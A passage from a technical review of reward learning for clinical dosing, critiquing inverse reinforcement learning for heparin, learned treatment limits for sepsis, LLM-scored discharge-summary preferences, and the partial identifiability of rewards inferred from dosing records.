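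Lim and Lee also used COMBO to train a policy on the aPTT reward. They used the learned reward to score the best version of that policy and the best version of their own, and the totals were similar. They infer that the aPTT strongly influences how clinicians dose heparin, which is not in dispute. But a policy trained to maximise the learned reward should score higher on it than a policy trained on a different reward. The similar totals suggest either that maximising the two rewards leads to much the same dosing in the simulator, or that COMBO held both policies close to the same recorded doses. Lim and Lee also conclude that their method performs as well as one built on a single clinical indicator, but the comparison can't show this for control of the aPTT, because the scores came from the learned reward.

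### Testing the learned reward with the written one

Lim and Lee argue for learning a reward on the grounds that clinicians consider much more than the aPTT, but their main evidence that the learned reward works is that it agrees with the aPTT. If the agreement is close, the learned reward adds little to a one-line aPTT formula. If the learned reward departs from the formula because clinicians were protecting a patient from bleeding, it does worse on this test. The test therefore cannot show that the network learned the broader set of considerations that motivated the study.

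The handwritten formula also enters the method earlier, through the simulator. The state leaves out the aPTT, so a simulated patient has no aPTT to score. Lim and Lee therefore trained the dynamics model to predict the aPTT reward along with the next state. The reward network doesn't use this prediction, so the claim to learn from dosing records alone fairly describes that network, but not the whole system, and especially not the part used for evaluation. The predicted score is also a rough guide to a patient's clotting, because the model predicts it from the current hour's dose and 16 variables that include no earlier doses.

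### Two clotting tests for another drug

The 16 state variables include two other clotting tests, prothrombin time (PT) and the international normalized ratio (INR), which adjusts PT for differences between laboratories. The reward network can use both, but they may not be good substitutes for the missing aPTT.

PT and INR are a poor guide to heparin dosing, because clinicians use them chiefly to guide warfarin, an oral anticoagulant. Patients with a clot often start on heparin and move to warfarin, with a few days on both. As the warfarin takes effect, the INR rises and the clinician stops the heparin. Neither the state nor the set of actions includes warfarin, so a network trained on such records could learn that a high INR goes with no heparin without learning anything about the goal of heparin treatment. It could also attribute to heparin a change that warfarin caused. In the companion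 study, the INR averaged 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual target on warfarin is 2 to 3, so some of these patients may well have been taking it, though liver disease and severe infection can also raise the INR.

A response to PT or INR wouldn't show that the learned reward captures what clinicians want from heparin beyond the aPTT. Comparing pairs of patients with the same aPTT but different risks of bleeding would give more convincing evidence. If the learned reward favoured a smaller dose increase for the patient at higher risk, it would capture a difference that the 2016 formula can't.

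### Are 1,911 records all expert?

Lim and Lee treat the MIMIC-III records as expert demonstrations because practising clinicians produced them. This assumption is hard to accept for heparin. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* cites a study in which up to two-thirds of patients at one institution received a non-optimal first dose.

Their own results raise the same doubt. They varied how many patients' records served as expert demonstrations and measured the policy's total reward.

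| Patients used as experts | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11.70 |
| 300 | 16.70 |
| 500 | 19.5 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 |
| 1,500 | 12.74 |

The reward fell by 35% when the number of patients rose from 500 to 1,500, ending close to its level with 100. If every record came from a consistent expert, adding records should help, or at least do no harm. Lim and Lee suggest that the records vary in quality and may not all be equally useful to the algorithm. They chose 500 patients for their main setup but give no clinical criterion for selecting those patients.

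The table may not mean much, though, because the paper doesn't specify which reward was used to score the policies. If it was the learned reward, each row has its own network with its own scale, so the totals can't be compared. If it was the aPTT reward and the test runs lasted 20 hours, like the training rollouts, the maximum is 20. A score of 19.5 would then mean that simulated patients were in range almost all the time, which would be surprisingly good for a policy that never sees the aPTT. The table also gives only one figure per row, so readers can't tell how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

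*OMG-RL* assumes that the clinicians were experts and relies on the aPTT formula to test its learned reward, but the companion study makes it harder to do both. Lim and colleagues estimated the clinicians' return under that formula at −2.47, against 3.48 for their best policy. A negative return means that patients spent more time out of range than in it, with early hours counting slightly more. They also note that clinicians' decisions don't always follow the aPTT. If those clinicians were experts, the formula misses much of what experts want and is a bad test of the learned reward. If the formula is a good test, the records contain a lot of poor dosing.

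### What the result is worth

Lim and Lee can reasonably answer the charge of circularity by saying that a new way to infer goals should first be tried where the answer is roughly known, as it is for heparin. Their reward network was not given the aPTT or its target range, yet the simulated aPTT score rose as the policy learned to maximise the network's reward. This shows that the whole procedure can run offline, from records to a reward to a policy, without obviously going wrong. It is also consistent with the idea that clinicians' doses carry some information about the aPTT target, even when the network's inputs exclude the aPTT.

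The heparin result gives less support to the larger hope of using the method for any drug. Learned rewards are most needed for drugs with no agreed indicator, and researchers could not repeat Lim and Lee's heparin check on those drugs. They would have to trust the network or examine it some other way.

Clinical outcomes would be an alternative, but the study reports nothing on bleeding, clots or survival. In the earlier *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance*, Lin, Stanley and colleagues (2018) trained a heparin dosing policy on records from MIMIC-III and Emory Healthcare. According to Liu, See and colleagues, Lin's group then examined how disagreement between the policy and physicians related to the number of clotting and bleeding complications. The sickest patients may have both unusual doses and more complications, which could distort this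 comparison, but it does measure the harms that heparin dosing is supposed to prevent.

### Later work

Lim's CV lists *OMG-RL* as a 2025 article in *Biomedical Engineering Advances*. Lim and Lee had acknowledged that the study was limited by its use of six dose levels, since real heparin doses are continuous, and that the method needed testing on patients from other places and populations.

The group's next heparin paper made some progress on the second, using a different method. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Personalized Anticoagulation Dosing in Critical Care*, Lim, Park and Lee (2025) trained policies on MIMIC-III and tested them on MIMIC-IV, then did the reverse. They judged the results partly by how well the action values matched aPTT targets. The paper appears to be the journal version of the companion study, which used the handwritten reward. The two databases come from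 the same Boston hospital and both include data from 2008 to 2012, so some patients may be in both, and the test gives little evidence of how a policy would perform elsewhere.

Lim's other dosing projects have also moved away from learning the reward. One concerns uncertainty in drug dosing. Another, MORE-CLEAR, uses a large language model to add clinical notes to the patient state in sepsis. Notes might mention the surgery or bleed that explains an unexpected dose, the kind of information the heparin records lacked. Lim still uses inverse reinforcement learning in a study, now under review, that assesses the safety of older drivers.

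Other heparin researchers still write the reward themselves. Liu, Li and colleagues smoothed the SOFA score for surgical sepsis in a 2025 study. They describe reward design for continuous states and doses as largely unexplored.

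## Middle positions: learned limits and learned preferences

Lim and Lee tried to recover the whole goal of heparin treatment from recorded doses. Other researchers agree that written rewards are incomplete but infer less from the dosing records. Some keep a written reward and use the records only to infer which doses clinicians avoid. Others learn from judgements that one patient's course went better than another's, so they don't need to assume that every dose was good.

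### Limits inferred from what clinicians avoid

A clinician who raises a vasopressor to improve blood pressure may stop well below the dose that a policy trained on a simple reward would recommend. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) found that, in sepsis, a standard reinforcement learning policy recommended more than 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute in 7.44% of decisions, while clinicians exceeded that dose in 2.27%. Fang and colleagues object to removing the high doses with a fixed cap because patients tolerate different amounts.

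Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the limit instead. It adds one factor to the probability that the maximum-entropy model gives a course of treatment τ:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) · ζ(τ) / Z

The reward R is written in advance, here from the SOFA score. The factor ζ is near 1 for a course that clinicians would allow and near 0 for one they would not. If a course would earn a high reward but clinicians hardly ever follow it, the model explains its absence with a low ζ. The cost of a decision is c = 1 − ζ, and the final policy solves

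maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ κ

where κ is the total cost allowed.

To learn ζ, an algorithm needs examples of treatment that breaks the limits, and the method assumes that clinicians' records contain none. Fang and colleagues therefore generate them:

1. They train a model on the records to predict the next dose and the patient's next state, given the history so far and a target for total future reward.
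2. They start the model from a real patient's state, set an unusually high target, and let it generate about ten steps. They label the result "violating".
3. They train a second network to assign low costs to recorded courses and high costs to generated ones.
4. They train a policy to maximise the SOFA reward within the cost limit.

The cost network is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, so the cost of a dose can depend on earlier treatment. This is an advantage over *OMG-RL*, whose reward network uses only data from the current hour.

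The second step is the weakest. Fang and colleagues reason that an algorithm optimized to earn more reward than experts do is likely to break the experts' limits. But a course of treatment can also earn a high reward because it was better than usual, and the method would then teach the policy to avoid it. When Fang and colleagues checked the generated doses, most were within the normal range and only some were inappropriate for the patient.

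### The sepsis experiment

Fang and colleagues used MIMIC-III, with 14,313 patients for training and 6,275 for validation. With the learned limit, their policy never recommended more than 0.11 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute or changed the dose by more than 0.10 between steps. With a written limit that penalised vasopressor doses above 1 and fluid above 2,000 mL in four hours, the policy gave almost no vasopressor.

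They conclude that the learned limit is safe without being overly conservative. That is doubtful, since they report typical doses of 0.1 to 0.2, which puts the policy's highest dose at the bottom of the usual range. The clinicians, who the method assumes respect the limits, sometimes gave seven times that dose. With the written limit, the penalty starts at 1 and gives the policy no reason to avoid 0.2, so something else in the training must have pushed the doses down. It may have done the same under the learned limit.

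Fang and colleagues report a typical error of 1.13 between their policy's vasopressor doses and the clinicians', compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. The 1.13 is also inconsistent with a maximum dose of 0.11, which would limit the policy's error on the same patients, in the same units, to about 0.34.

To compare policies, they drew equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, ranked them by how closely their treatment matched a policy's doses, and scored the policy by the percentage of survivors in the closer half. A policy unrelated to survival would score about 50%. The standard policy scored 51.15% and theirs scored 60.00%, the paper's headline improvement of 8.85 points. But the same algorithm scored 58.90% with no limit, so the learned limit added only 1.1 points, less than the reported variation between runs. The learned limit added 3 to 5 points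 to three other algorithms, but a limit written by GPT-4 did better for one of them.

Fang and colleagues also show that patients with higher learned costs died more often, and take this as evidence that the costs reflect the quality of treatment. But the costs also rise with SOFA and lactate, so they may only reflect how sick the patients were. A limit on treatment should separate a dangerous dose from a safe one in the same patient, and the mortality comparison doesn't test whether the learned costs do this.

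Fang and colleagues assume that the recorded treatment both respects the limits and earns the most reward possible, though they acknowledge that this may not hold. The assumption defeats the purpose of inferring only the limits, which was to place less weight on clinicians' choices.

### How discharge summaries become preferences

Tan and colleagues drop the assumption that recorded treatment is close to optimal. Their method, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), takes its evidence of what counts as good from the discharge summary, where a clinician describes how the patient responded and recovered. It uses the recorded doses only to show what happened during treatment.

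A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each summary and gives the stay a score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Course of the stay |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, with something that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting harm, or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

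The language model scores each stay separately. A program then pairs each stay with others that scored lower by at least a minimum gap, and counts the higher-scored stay as preferred. The language model also rates each summary's relevance from 0 to 1. A summary that clearly describes fluids, vasopressors and blood pressure gets a high rating, and one mostly about an unrelated condition gets a low one.

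The reward is a neural network that takes in 48 measurements and the two doses and gives a number for each four-hour step. Adding up the steps gives a total R for the stay. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse paired comparisons, turns two totals into a probability:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Suppose patient A scored 5 and patient B scored 3, and the untrained network gives A's stay a total of 1.0 and B's a total of 0.6. The formula then gives a 60% chance that A's stay is the preferred one. Ordinary training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which here is 0.51. If training moves the totals to 2.0 and 0, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

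Tan and colleagues modify this loss in two ways:

loss = w · log(1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

w = Δ · ηᵢ · ηⱼ and m = m₀ + αΔ

Δ is the gap between the two scores and η is each summary's relevance. The margin m requires a wider separation between stays whose scores are further apart. The weight w is greater when the gap is large and both summaries are relevant. For A and B the gap is 2, so relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of 1.44. If B's summary were mostly about a hip fracture and rated 0.4, the weight would be 0.72.

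The loss depends only on the totals, so it pushes up the reward of every step in A's stay by the same amount, including any step where the dose was a mistake. The network has to learn from thousands of other pairs which doses should have a higher reward. It is also subject to the bias that Bica and colleagues tried to correct, in which a drug looks harmful because sicker patients receive more of it. However, the trained reward did not penalise all treatment. It favoured low doses for patients with a SOFA score below 5, but moderate doses over minimal ones when the score was above 15.

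### Why a ranking can point beyond the demonstrators

Suppose three clinicians start heparin in similar patients and take 24, 18 and 12 hours to bring the aPTT into range. The doses alone don't show whether the slowest clinician made a mistake or was deliberately cautious. An algorithm that treats all three as roughly optimal will infer a goal under which 18 hours is about right.

Now suppose someone ranks the 12-hour course first and the 24-hour course last. A reward that falls with each hour out of range fits this ranking, and it would be higher for an 8-hour course than for any course in the records. An algorithm could look for doses that achieve this, even though none of the three clinicians did. Tan and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Brown, Goo, Nagarajan and Niekum on extrapolating beyond suboptimal demonstrations in this way.

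The trend in the ranking may not continue at larger doses. A dose large enough to reach the range in two hours might cause a bleed, and a reward fitted to these three courses would not account for that risk. Tan and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping their policies near the recorded doses, which also limits how much a policy can improve on the clinicians.

Simulations can test the idea because the researchers know the true reward. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and three treatments, where survival earns +1 and death −1. Its 10,000 recorded episodes come from a near-optimal policy with 10% noise, so this set-up leaves little room to show that preferences can lead to a much better policy.

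### Recovery and survival under the learned reward

To avoid scoring each policy by its own reward, Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's treatment was from a policy's recommendations and related that distance to the patient's outcome, adjusting for age and initial severity. The table shows the differences in outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance. An organ-support-free day is a day in the first seven on which the patient is alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis.

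| Reward used to train the policy | Organ-support-free days | Hours until shock resolved | Odds of death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | −0.84 | +7.79 | × 1.62 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.35 | × 1.65 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.12 | × 1.65 |
| Early-warning score | −0.49 | +6.46 | × 1.36 |
| None (random doses) | +0.21 | −4.17 | × 0.99 |

Disagreement with the learned-reward policy was therefore associated with slower recovery than disagreement with the other policies, and with about the same increase in deaths as disagreement with the two conventional-reward policies. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, where the figures for organ-support-free days were −0.59 for the learned reward and −0.52 for the survival-only reward, with overlapping confidence intervals.

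The last row of the table casts doubt on the recovery results. Patients whose treatment was further from random doses came out of shock about four hours sooner. Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent, but this one is nearly as large as the survival policy's and in the opposite direction, with a confidence interval far from zero. This is probably because many patients needed little treatment and recovered quickly, and their low doses were far from the random ones, which are middling on average.

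The same effect could make any policy that recommends light treatment look better than it is, including the learned-reward policy, which does so for milder cases. The recovery measures add to this bias because both count vasopressor use as a bad sign. A patient who receives more of the drug than the policy recommends departs from the policy and, by definition, is still in shock. Adjusting for severity at the start can't remove differences that appear later. Tan and colleagues state that their results are associations, not treatment effects.

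They also checked how the reward itself correlated with patient outcomes. Its total over a stay correlated at 0.48 with organ-support-free days, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward, and at −0.57 with death, compared with −0.64. When they shuffled the scores among patients and trained again, the correlations almost disappeared, so the summaries supply information. The reward's strongest correlation, 0.59, was with where patients went after discharge, but this is less impressive because the summaries include the discharge destination and the language model's instructions explain how to use it.

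### Scoring a stay after it has ended

Every discharge summary is written after the outcome is known. The scoring scale gives deaths 1 or 2 and survivors 3 to 5, so a patient who died never ranks above one who lived in any pair. The learned reward therefore partly rewards luck, and *medR* criticizes rewards based on survival alone for the same reason.

With enough patients, luck should partly average out, because among stays with similar doses, some will go well by chance and others badly. Differences in patients' underlying health won't average out if they also affect the doses and aren't captured in the measurements.

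To check the language model's scores, Tan and colleagues had three clinicians score 150 of the summaries on the same scale. The clinicians' agreement with the model was 0.910 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with one another was 0.917. This is good evidence that the model scores summaries much as clinicians do. It doesn't address hindsight bias, since the clinicians read the same summaries and knew the same outcomes.

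It also does not rule out mistakes that matter for training. The model and a clinician gave exactly the same score 72% of the time. Most of the other scores differed by one point, which is enough to create a false preference between two similar stays. Requiring a minimum gap between paired scores and giving large gaps extra weight both reduce this problem. Tan and colleagues also used settings that make the model give the same answer each time, but a consistent mistake, such as reading a certain phrase too favourably, would affect every summary that contains that phrase.

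Documentation habits also affect the results. If two patients receive the same care but their clinicians write very different summaries, the relevance weight gives more influence to the clinician who describes the vasopressors in detail. Tan and colleagues present the weight as a way to reduce noise from uninformative notes, and removing it slightly weakened the reward's correlations, for example from 0.48 to 0.44 for organ-support-free days. But clinicians agreed less about relevance (0.684) than about the main score. The study also required a summary dated within 14 days of leaving intensive care, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge may favour well-documented patients.

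The scale partly reflects the researchers' own preferences, which they wrote in prose where other designers use weights. It ranks a sudden death below a slow and inevitable one, which many families would dispute. The instructions place patients discharged to hospice at 3, below those who go to rehabilitation, and a patient who chose comfort over further treatment might dispute that. As with a handwritten reward, critics can at least read these preferences and propose changes.

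Tan and colleagues accept that the reward may inherit biases from both the notes and the language model, and suggest modelling the uncertainty in the scores. They also suggest using notes written during the stay, so that the reward can change over time. This would also help with hindsight bias, because a clinician writing a note on the second day judges the treatment without knowing the outcome.

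### Asking clinicians directly

Researchers can also collect preferences directly from clinicians instead of extracting them from notes. VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, adds intensivists' preferences to offline reinforcement learning for ventilator settings. The study developed the system on 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). Patients whose care was closer to the system's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. As the commentary points out, clinicians may agree with the system more often when a patient is easy to manage. VentPilot also scored higher than clinicians on a separate estimate of policy value,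 but that estimate used the study's own reward, so it can't show that the reward is right.

Intensivists have different preferences, which a single reward hides. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) models each clinician's preferences separately. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from feedback on individual choices, updates these preferences after each cycle of advice, while the safety limits stay the same for everyone. This should make the advice more acceptable to each clinician, but it could also reinforce bad habits that fall within the safety limits.

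Patients may also disagree with clinicians. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* scores the same case from a community perspective and from a physician's, then combines the two scores using one learned weight. In experiments where both groups were simulated, the weight moved towards physicians when the community's feedback was noisier and towards the community when the physicians' feedback was more biased. The method predicts outcomes and doesn't choose doses. To apply it to dosing, someone would still have to decide what counts as bias when a patient and an intensivist want different things.

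PiPrO also describes an approach that leaves some of the goal unstated. Set-valued reinforcement learning finds all the treatments whose expected reward is close to the best, and the clinician or patient chooses among them by considering side effects, cost or anything else the reward omits. For example, two heparin rates might have nearly the same expected time in range, and a clinician worried about bleeding could choose the lower one without having to quantify that worry. The approach fails when the omitted concern is large, because a rate with a much lower expected reward is never among the choices, even if it is the right one for a patient who had surgery yesterday.

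## Whether dosing records determine a reward at all

Dosing records cannot determine a single reward, even if the clinicians chose every dose well by their own standards and the database is large enough for an algorithm to learn exactly how often they give each dose to each kind of patient. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) sets out which rewards remain possible given different kinds of data, and many remain possible given recorded behaviour. How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for.

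### Different rewards, identical doses

If clinicians always pick the best dose, a reward of zero for every patient at every hour fits their records perfectly, because it makes every dose optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions this case and a nearly as uninformative one, in which the dose clinicians chose gets a positive reward and every other dose gets zero. Ng and Russell's rule of preferring the reward with the widest margin between the chosen dose and the alternatives excludes the zero reward, but researchers choose that rule themselves rather than derive it from the data.

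The Boltzmann-rational model also excludes the constant reward, which would have clinicians give all doses equally often. But it can't separate how much clinicians value a result from how consistently they choose. Suppose they raise the heparin rate for 80% of similar patients and leave it alone for 20%. The model then requires

exp(α × difference in value) = 80 / 20, so α × difference in value = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

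The records fit a reward difference of 1.39 with α = 1 and a difference of 0.139 with α = 10 equally well. The clinicians may care a lot and choose rather loosely, or care a little and choose very consistently. Van der Laan and colleagues deal with this by fixing α at 1 and measuring rewards in those units. Rescaling doesn't change ratios, so records could still show that clinicians count a result above the range as seven times as bad as one below it. But the records don't allow rewards to be compared between hospitals. If clinicians elsewhere raise the rate 95% of the time, the product of α and the difference is 2.94, and they may value the result more or just be more consistent.

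Potential-based shaping, which appeared earlier as a way to design rewards, is a further source of ambiguity. Give each patient condition s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Entering a condition adds its discounted potential to the patient's total reward, and leaving it subtracts its potential, so over a long course all these terms cancel except the potential of the starting condition. The choice of doses can't affect that term, so the best policy stays the same.

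For example, suppose each test result in range earns +1 and any other result earns −1, with γ = 0.9. Suppose also that the potential is 10 when the patient is above range and 0 otherwise. A patient who goes above range and comes back at the next test originally earns −1 and then +1, for a total of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. Under the shaped reward, the same patient earns +8 and then −9, for the same total of 8 − 0.9 × 9 = −0.1. Someone who read only the +8 would conclude that the clinicians wanted to give too much heparin.

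Cao and colleagues show how large this family of rewards is under the maximum causal entropy model. Pick any value v(s) for each condition, and exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the amount of randomness. With 200 patient conditions and six doses, the reward consists of 1,200 numbers, one for each combination of condition and dose. The dose probabilities in each condition must add up to 1, so the records give only five independent probabilities per condition, or 1,000 in total. That means 200 of the reward's numbers can be chosen freely. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity in a reward that depends on condition and dose, once the dynamics, discount factor and randomness are fixed.

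Skalse and colleagues find more ambiguity when the reward also depends on what happens after the dose, because choices reveal only its average over the possible results. For the earlier patients with an aPTT of 52 seconds, raising the rate gave a 10% chance of a result below range, 70% in range and 20% above, while leaving it unchanged gave 55%, 40% and 5%. Reward B comes from the same example, and rewards C and D are new. The last two columns show how often a clinician with α = 2 would raise the rate, first at this hospital and then at another.

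| Reward | Below range | In range | Above range | Raises rate, first hospital | Raises rate, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1 | +1 | −7 | 35% | 84% |
| C | 0 | 0 | −2 | 35% | 48% |
| D | +0.67 | 0 | 0 | 35% | 34% |

Reward B weighs clots against bleeding, C penalises only the risk of bleeding, and D rewards keeping the patient's blood too prone to clot. At the first hospital, leaving the rate alone is better by 0.3 under all three. If the Bayesian method starts with the three equally probable, each will still have a probability of one third after a million such patients.

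### When any of them will do

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result when it is used. The first hospital could therefore train a policy on B, C or D and get the same advice for these patients, as long as their response to heparin doesn't change. Van der Laan and colleagues add that if the hospital stops offering a treatment, the records are enough to predict how the same clinicians would choose among the remaining ones, even though the reward is still ambiguous.

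The reward adds little here because, in the Boltzmann-rational model, the best dose for each condition is the one clinicians gave most often. An analyst could find that dose by counting, and the reward was supposed to be useful where counting fails.

### When the choice of reward changes the dose

Patients at the second hospital in the table are resistant to heparin. Raising the rate gives a 30% chance of a result below range, 68% in range and 2% above, while leaving it unchanged gives 80%, 20% and 0%. Most clinicians would raise it. Raising it is also the better choice under reward B, but leaving it unchanged is better under C and D, and the first hospital's records don't rule out either of those rewards.

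Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever average rewards we pick for the doses whose effects differ between two hospitals, some reward function fits the first hospital's records perfectly and gives those averages at the second. The proof requires a reward that can depend on the patient's next condition. If the reward depends only on the present condition and the dose, we can no longer pick the averages freely, but the records still can't rule out shaping, which can also change the best policy when patients respond differently.

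A problem can arise even if the patients don't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if data can't reveal shaping, it can't guarantee that a reward will transfer to a different discount factor either. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward above gives −0.1 for going above the range and back and 1.9 for two results in range. Suppose a hospital reuses that reward but sets γ to 0.6 to give more weight to the next few hours. Going above the range and back now earns 8 − 0.6 × 9 = 2.6 and two results in range earn 1.6, so a policy that maximizes the reward would choose an overdose.

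A new drug raises the same difficulty, since its doses have different effects and clinicians have never chosen among them. Trying to improve on clinicians raises it too. A planner could do better by predicting more accurately how each patient will respond. But the clinicians chose doses based on the responses they expected, so combining the reward learned from those doses with a better dynamics model is mathematically much like using it at another hospital. A planner could also try doses that nobody gave, but the records don't show how clinicians would have valued those.

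### Bleeding that nobody charted

All of this holds even if the chart contains everything the clinician knew, which it rarely does. In an invented example, 100 patients have identical charts showing an aPTT of 52 seconds. In 30 of them, the clinician sees blood oozing around a catheter and sensibly stops the heparin, but nobody charts the bleeding. The clinician raises the rate for the other 70, which is also sensible.

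An algorithm with only the charts finds 70 increases and 30 stopped infusions for what looks like the same patient. Suppose it starts with a reward of +1 for a result in range and −1 for any other. Raising the rate is worth 0.4, as before. If stopping heparin leaves 5% of patients in range and 95% below it, stopping is worth −0.9. With α = 2, a clinician pursuing this reward would stop the infusion about 7% of the time, but the records show 30%. The algorithm can match the records by adding a bonus of 0.88 for giving no heparin, whatever happens to the aPTT, which makes the clinician appear to value a low dose for its own sake. Lowering α from 2 to 0.65 would fit equally well and make the clinician look careless. More records of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same 70–30 split.

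Both explanations lead to dangerous dosing. A policy that always picks the best dose would raise the rate for all 100 patients, including the 30 who are bleeding. A policy that copies the clinicians' proportions would raise it for about 21 of the bleeding patients and stop heparin for about 21 of the others. In other groups of patients, the bonus makes stopping heparin score higher than raising the rate whenever raising it is actually better by less than 0.88.

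Omitting bleeding can also distort the dynamics model. If the bleeding patients later need transfusions, the model may attribute the transfusions to stopping heparin. The algorithm would then need an even larger bonus if the reward penalises transfusions.

In a similar example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a driver reacts to the car ahead slowing down, but the data don't record the slowing. The standard calculation then implies that any policy would do as well as the driver. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates what only the expert can see, such as the bleeding, from disturbances that the expert can't see either. A faulty pump might change both the dose a patient gets and the next aPTT without the clinician knowing, so interviews or notes might reveal the bleeding but not the fault.

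A learned reward can also reflect the clinician's beliefs and constraints if the state omits them, a problem that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns of in its review of research on travel behaviour. For instance, if a ward has too few nurses at night to adjust infusions, its clinicians may seem to prefer steady rates.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information is missing by adding a small adjustment for each patient to one shared reward. On MIMIC-IV records of low blood pressure, the shared reward alone matched 63.2% of treatment decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89.4%. When they hid everything except the time, the average size of the adjustments rose from 5.63 to 13.66. Restoring a few measurements that provide little information about treatment hardly changed that average.

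The size of the adjustments therefore seems to reflect how much relevant information is missing. The improvement in matching is less impressive, because each patient gets up to 120 adjustable numbers, and matching reached about 90% whichever measurements the researchers hid. Benac and colleagues also assume that clinicians were close to optimal. This suits the question here, but it means the method treats any real mistake as missing information. The method can indicate that a reward is unreliable, but it can't recover missing information such as the bleeding.

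### Restricting the form of the reward

The readable reward for low blood pressure used only five measurements, and such a restriction also reduces the number of rewards that fit the records. In the heparin example, researchers might fix the reward in advance at +1 for a result in range and −1 for a result below range, and learn only the value for a result above range. With α = 2, the first hospital's 35% then gives exactly −7 for that value, and rewards C and D are no longer possible.

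But that answer comes largely from the assumption. If the researchers had set a result below range at −3, the same records would give −13 for a result above it. Real records would constrain the form more than this example, because they include patients with other test results and other responses to heparin. Even so, when the researchers reran the low-blood-pressure model, the reward kept its extreme values but not its middle ones. For sedation, equal weights matched clinicians' doses almost as well as learned weights did.

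Fu and colleagues made the reward depend only on the patient's condition, not the dose. Cao and colleagues work out when this restriction is enough to determine the reward. In their simplest result for random outcomes, each condition must have at least as many doses with independent effects as it has possible next conditions, and the conditions must also be linked in a certain way. With six heparin dose levels, the first requirement can be met only if no patient can move to more than six conditions in the next hour. A weaker requirement can sometimes suffice, but researchers would have to check it against estimated transition probabilities. There may also be no reward of this form that fits the clinicians' choices.

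Economists usually fix the reward of one reference action instead, such as replacing the engine in a well-known study of bus maintenance. A heparin researcher could give "no heparin" an immediate reward of zero in every condition, which leaves only one reward that fits. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't rule out any pattern of choices. That defence works if the reward is used only in one hospital. If it is used elsewhere, the zero becomes a medical claim that an hour without heparin is, in itself, equally good for a patient with a growing clot and a patient with a bleed.

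None of these restrictions helps with the uncharted bleeding. If the reward cannot depend on the dose, it cannot include a bonus for giving no heparin, but the algorithm would then have to fit the stopped infusions in some other way, perhaps by rewarding a low aPTT.

### Reporting more than one reward

Researchers can also keep every reward that fits the dosing records. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts work that describes this whole set with its own approach, which uses least squares to select one reward from it. A single reward is convenient, and researchers can calculate how precisely the data determine it, but even a precise estimate may differ from the reward the clinicians had.

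With the full set of rewards that fit the records, a hospital can test each recommendation against all of them. At the first hospital, leaving the rate alone is best under B, C and D, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the dose. At the second, the best choice depends on which reward is used, and a system that reported this could leave the decision to a clinician. This is more useful than a single confident answer, though a system that allows for too many rewards would refer nearly every difficult case to a clinician.

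The Bayesian method also gives each reward a probability, but where the records can't separate two rewards, their relative probability comes entirely from the prior. If an analyst starts by giving B a 90% probability and C and D 5% each, B will still have a 90% probability however many patients the first hospital adds, and readers could easily mistake that figure for evidence from the records. Both approaches also assume that some candidate reward is right, which fails if the true reason for a dose was never in the chart.

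Preference comparisons can narrow the set of possible rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare short stretches of treatment, and their errors follow the Boltzmann model exactly with a known α, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen to a patient. Comparisons of whole courses of treatment cannot rule out some reward shaping. Tan and colleagues compared whole hospital stays, so their learned reward can rank stays correctly and still credit the wrong hours. Asking clinicians to compare four-hour stretches would help in principle, but their errors are unlikely to follow the Boltzmann model exactly.

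### Learning from differences between hospitals

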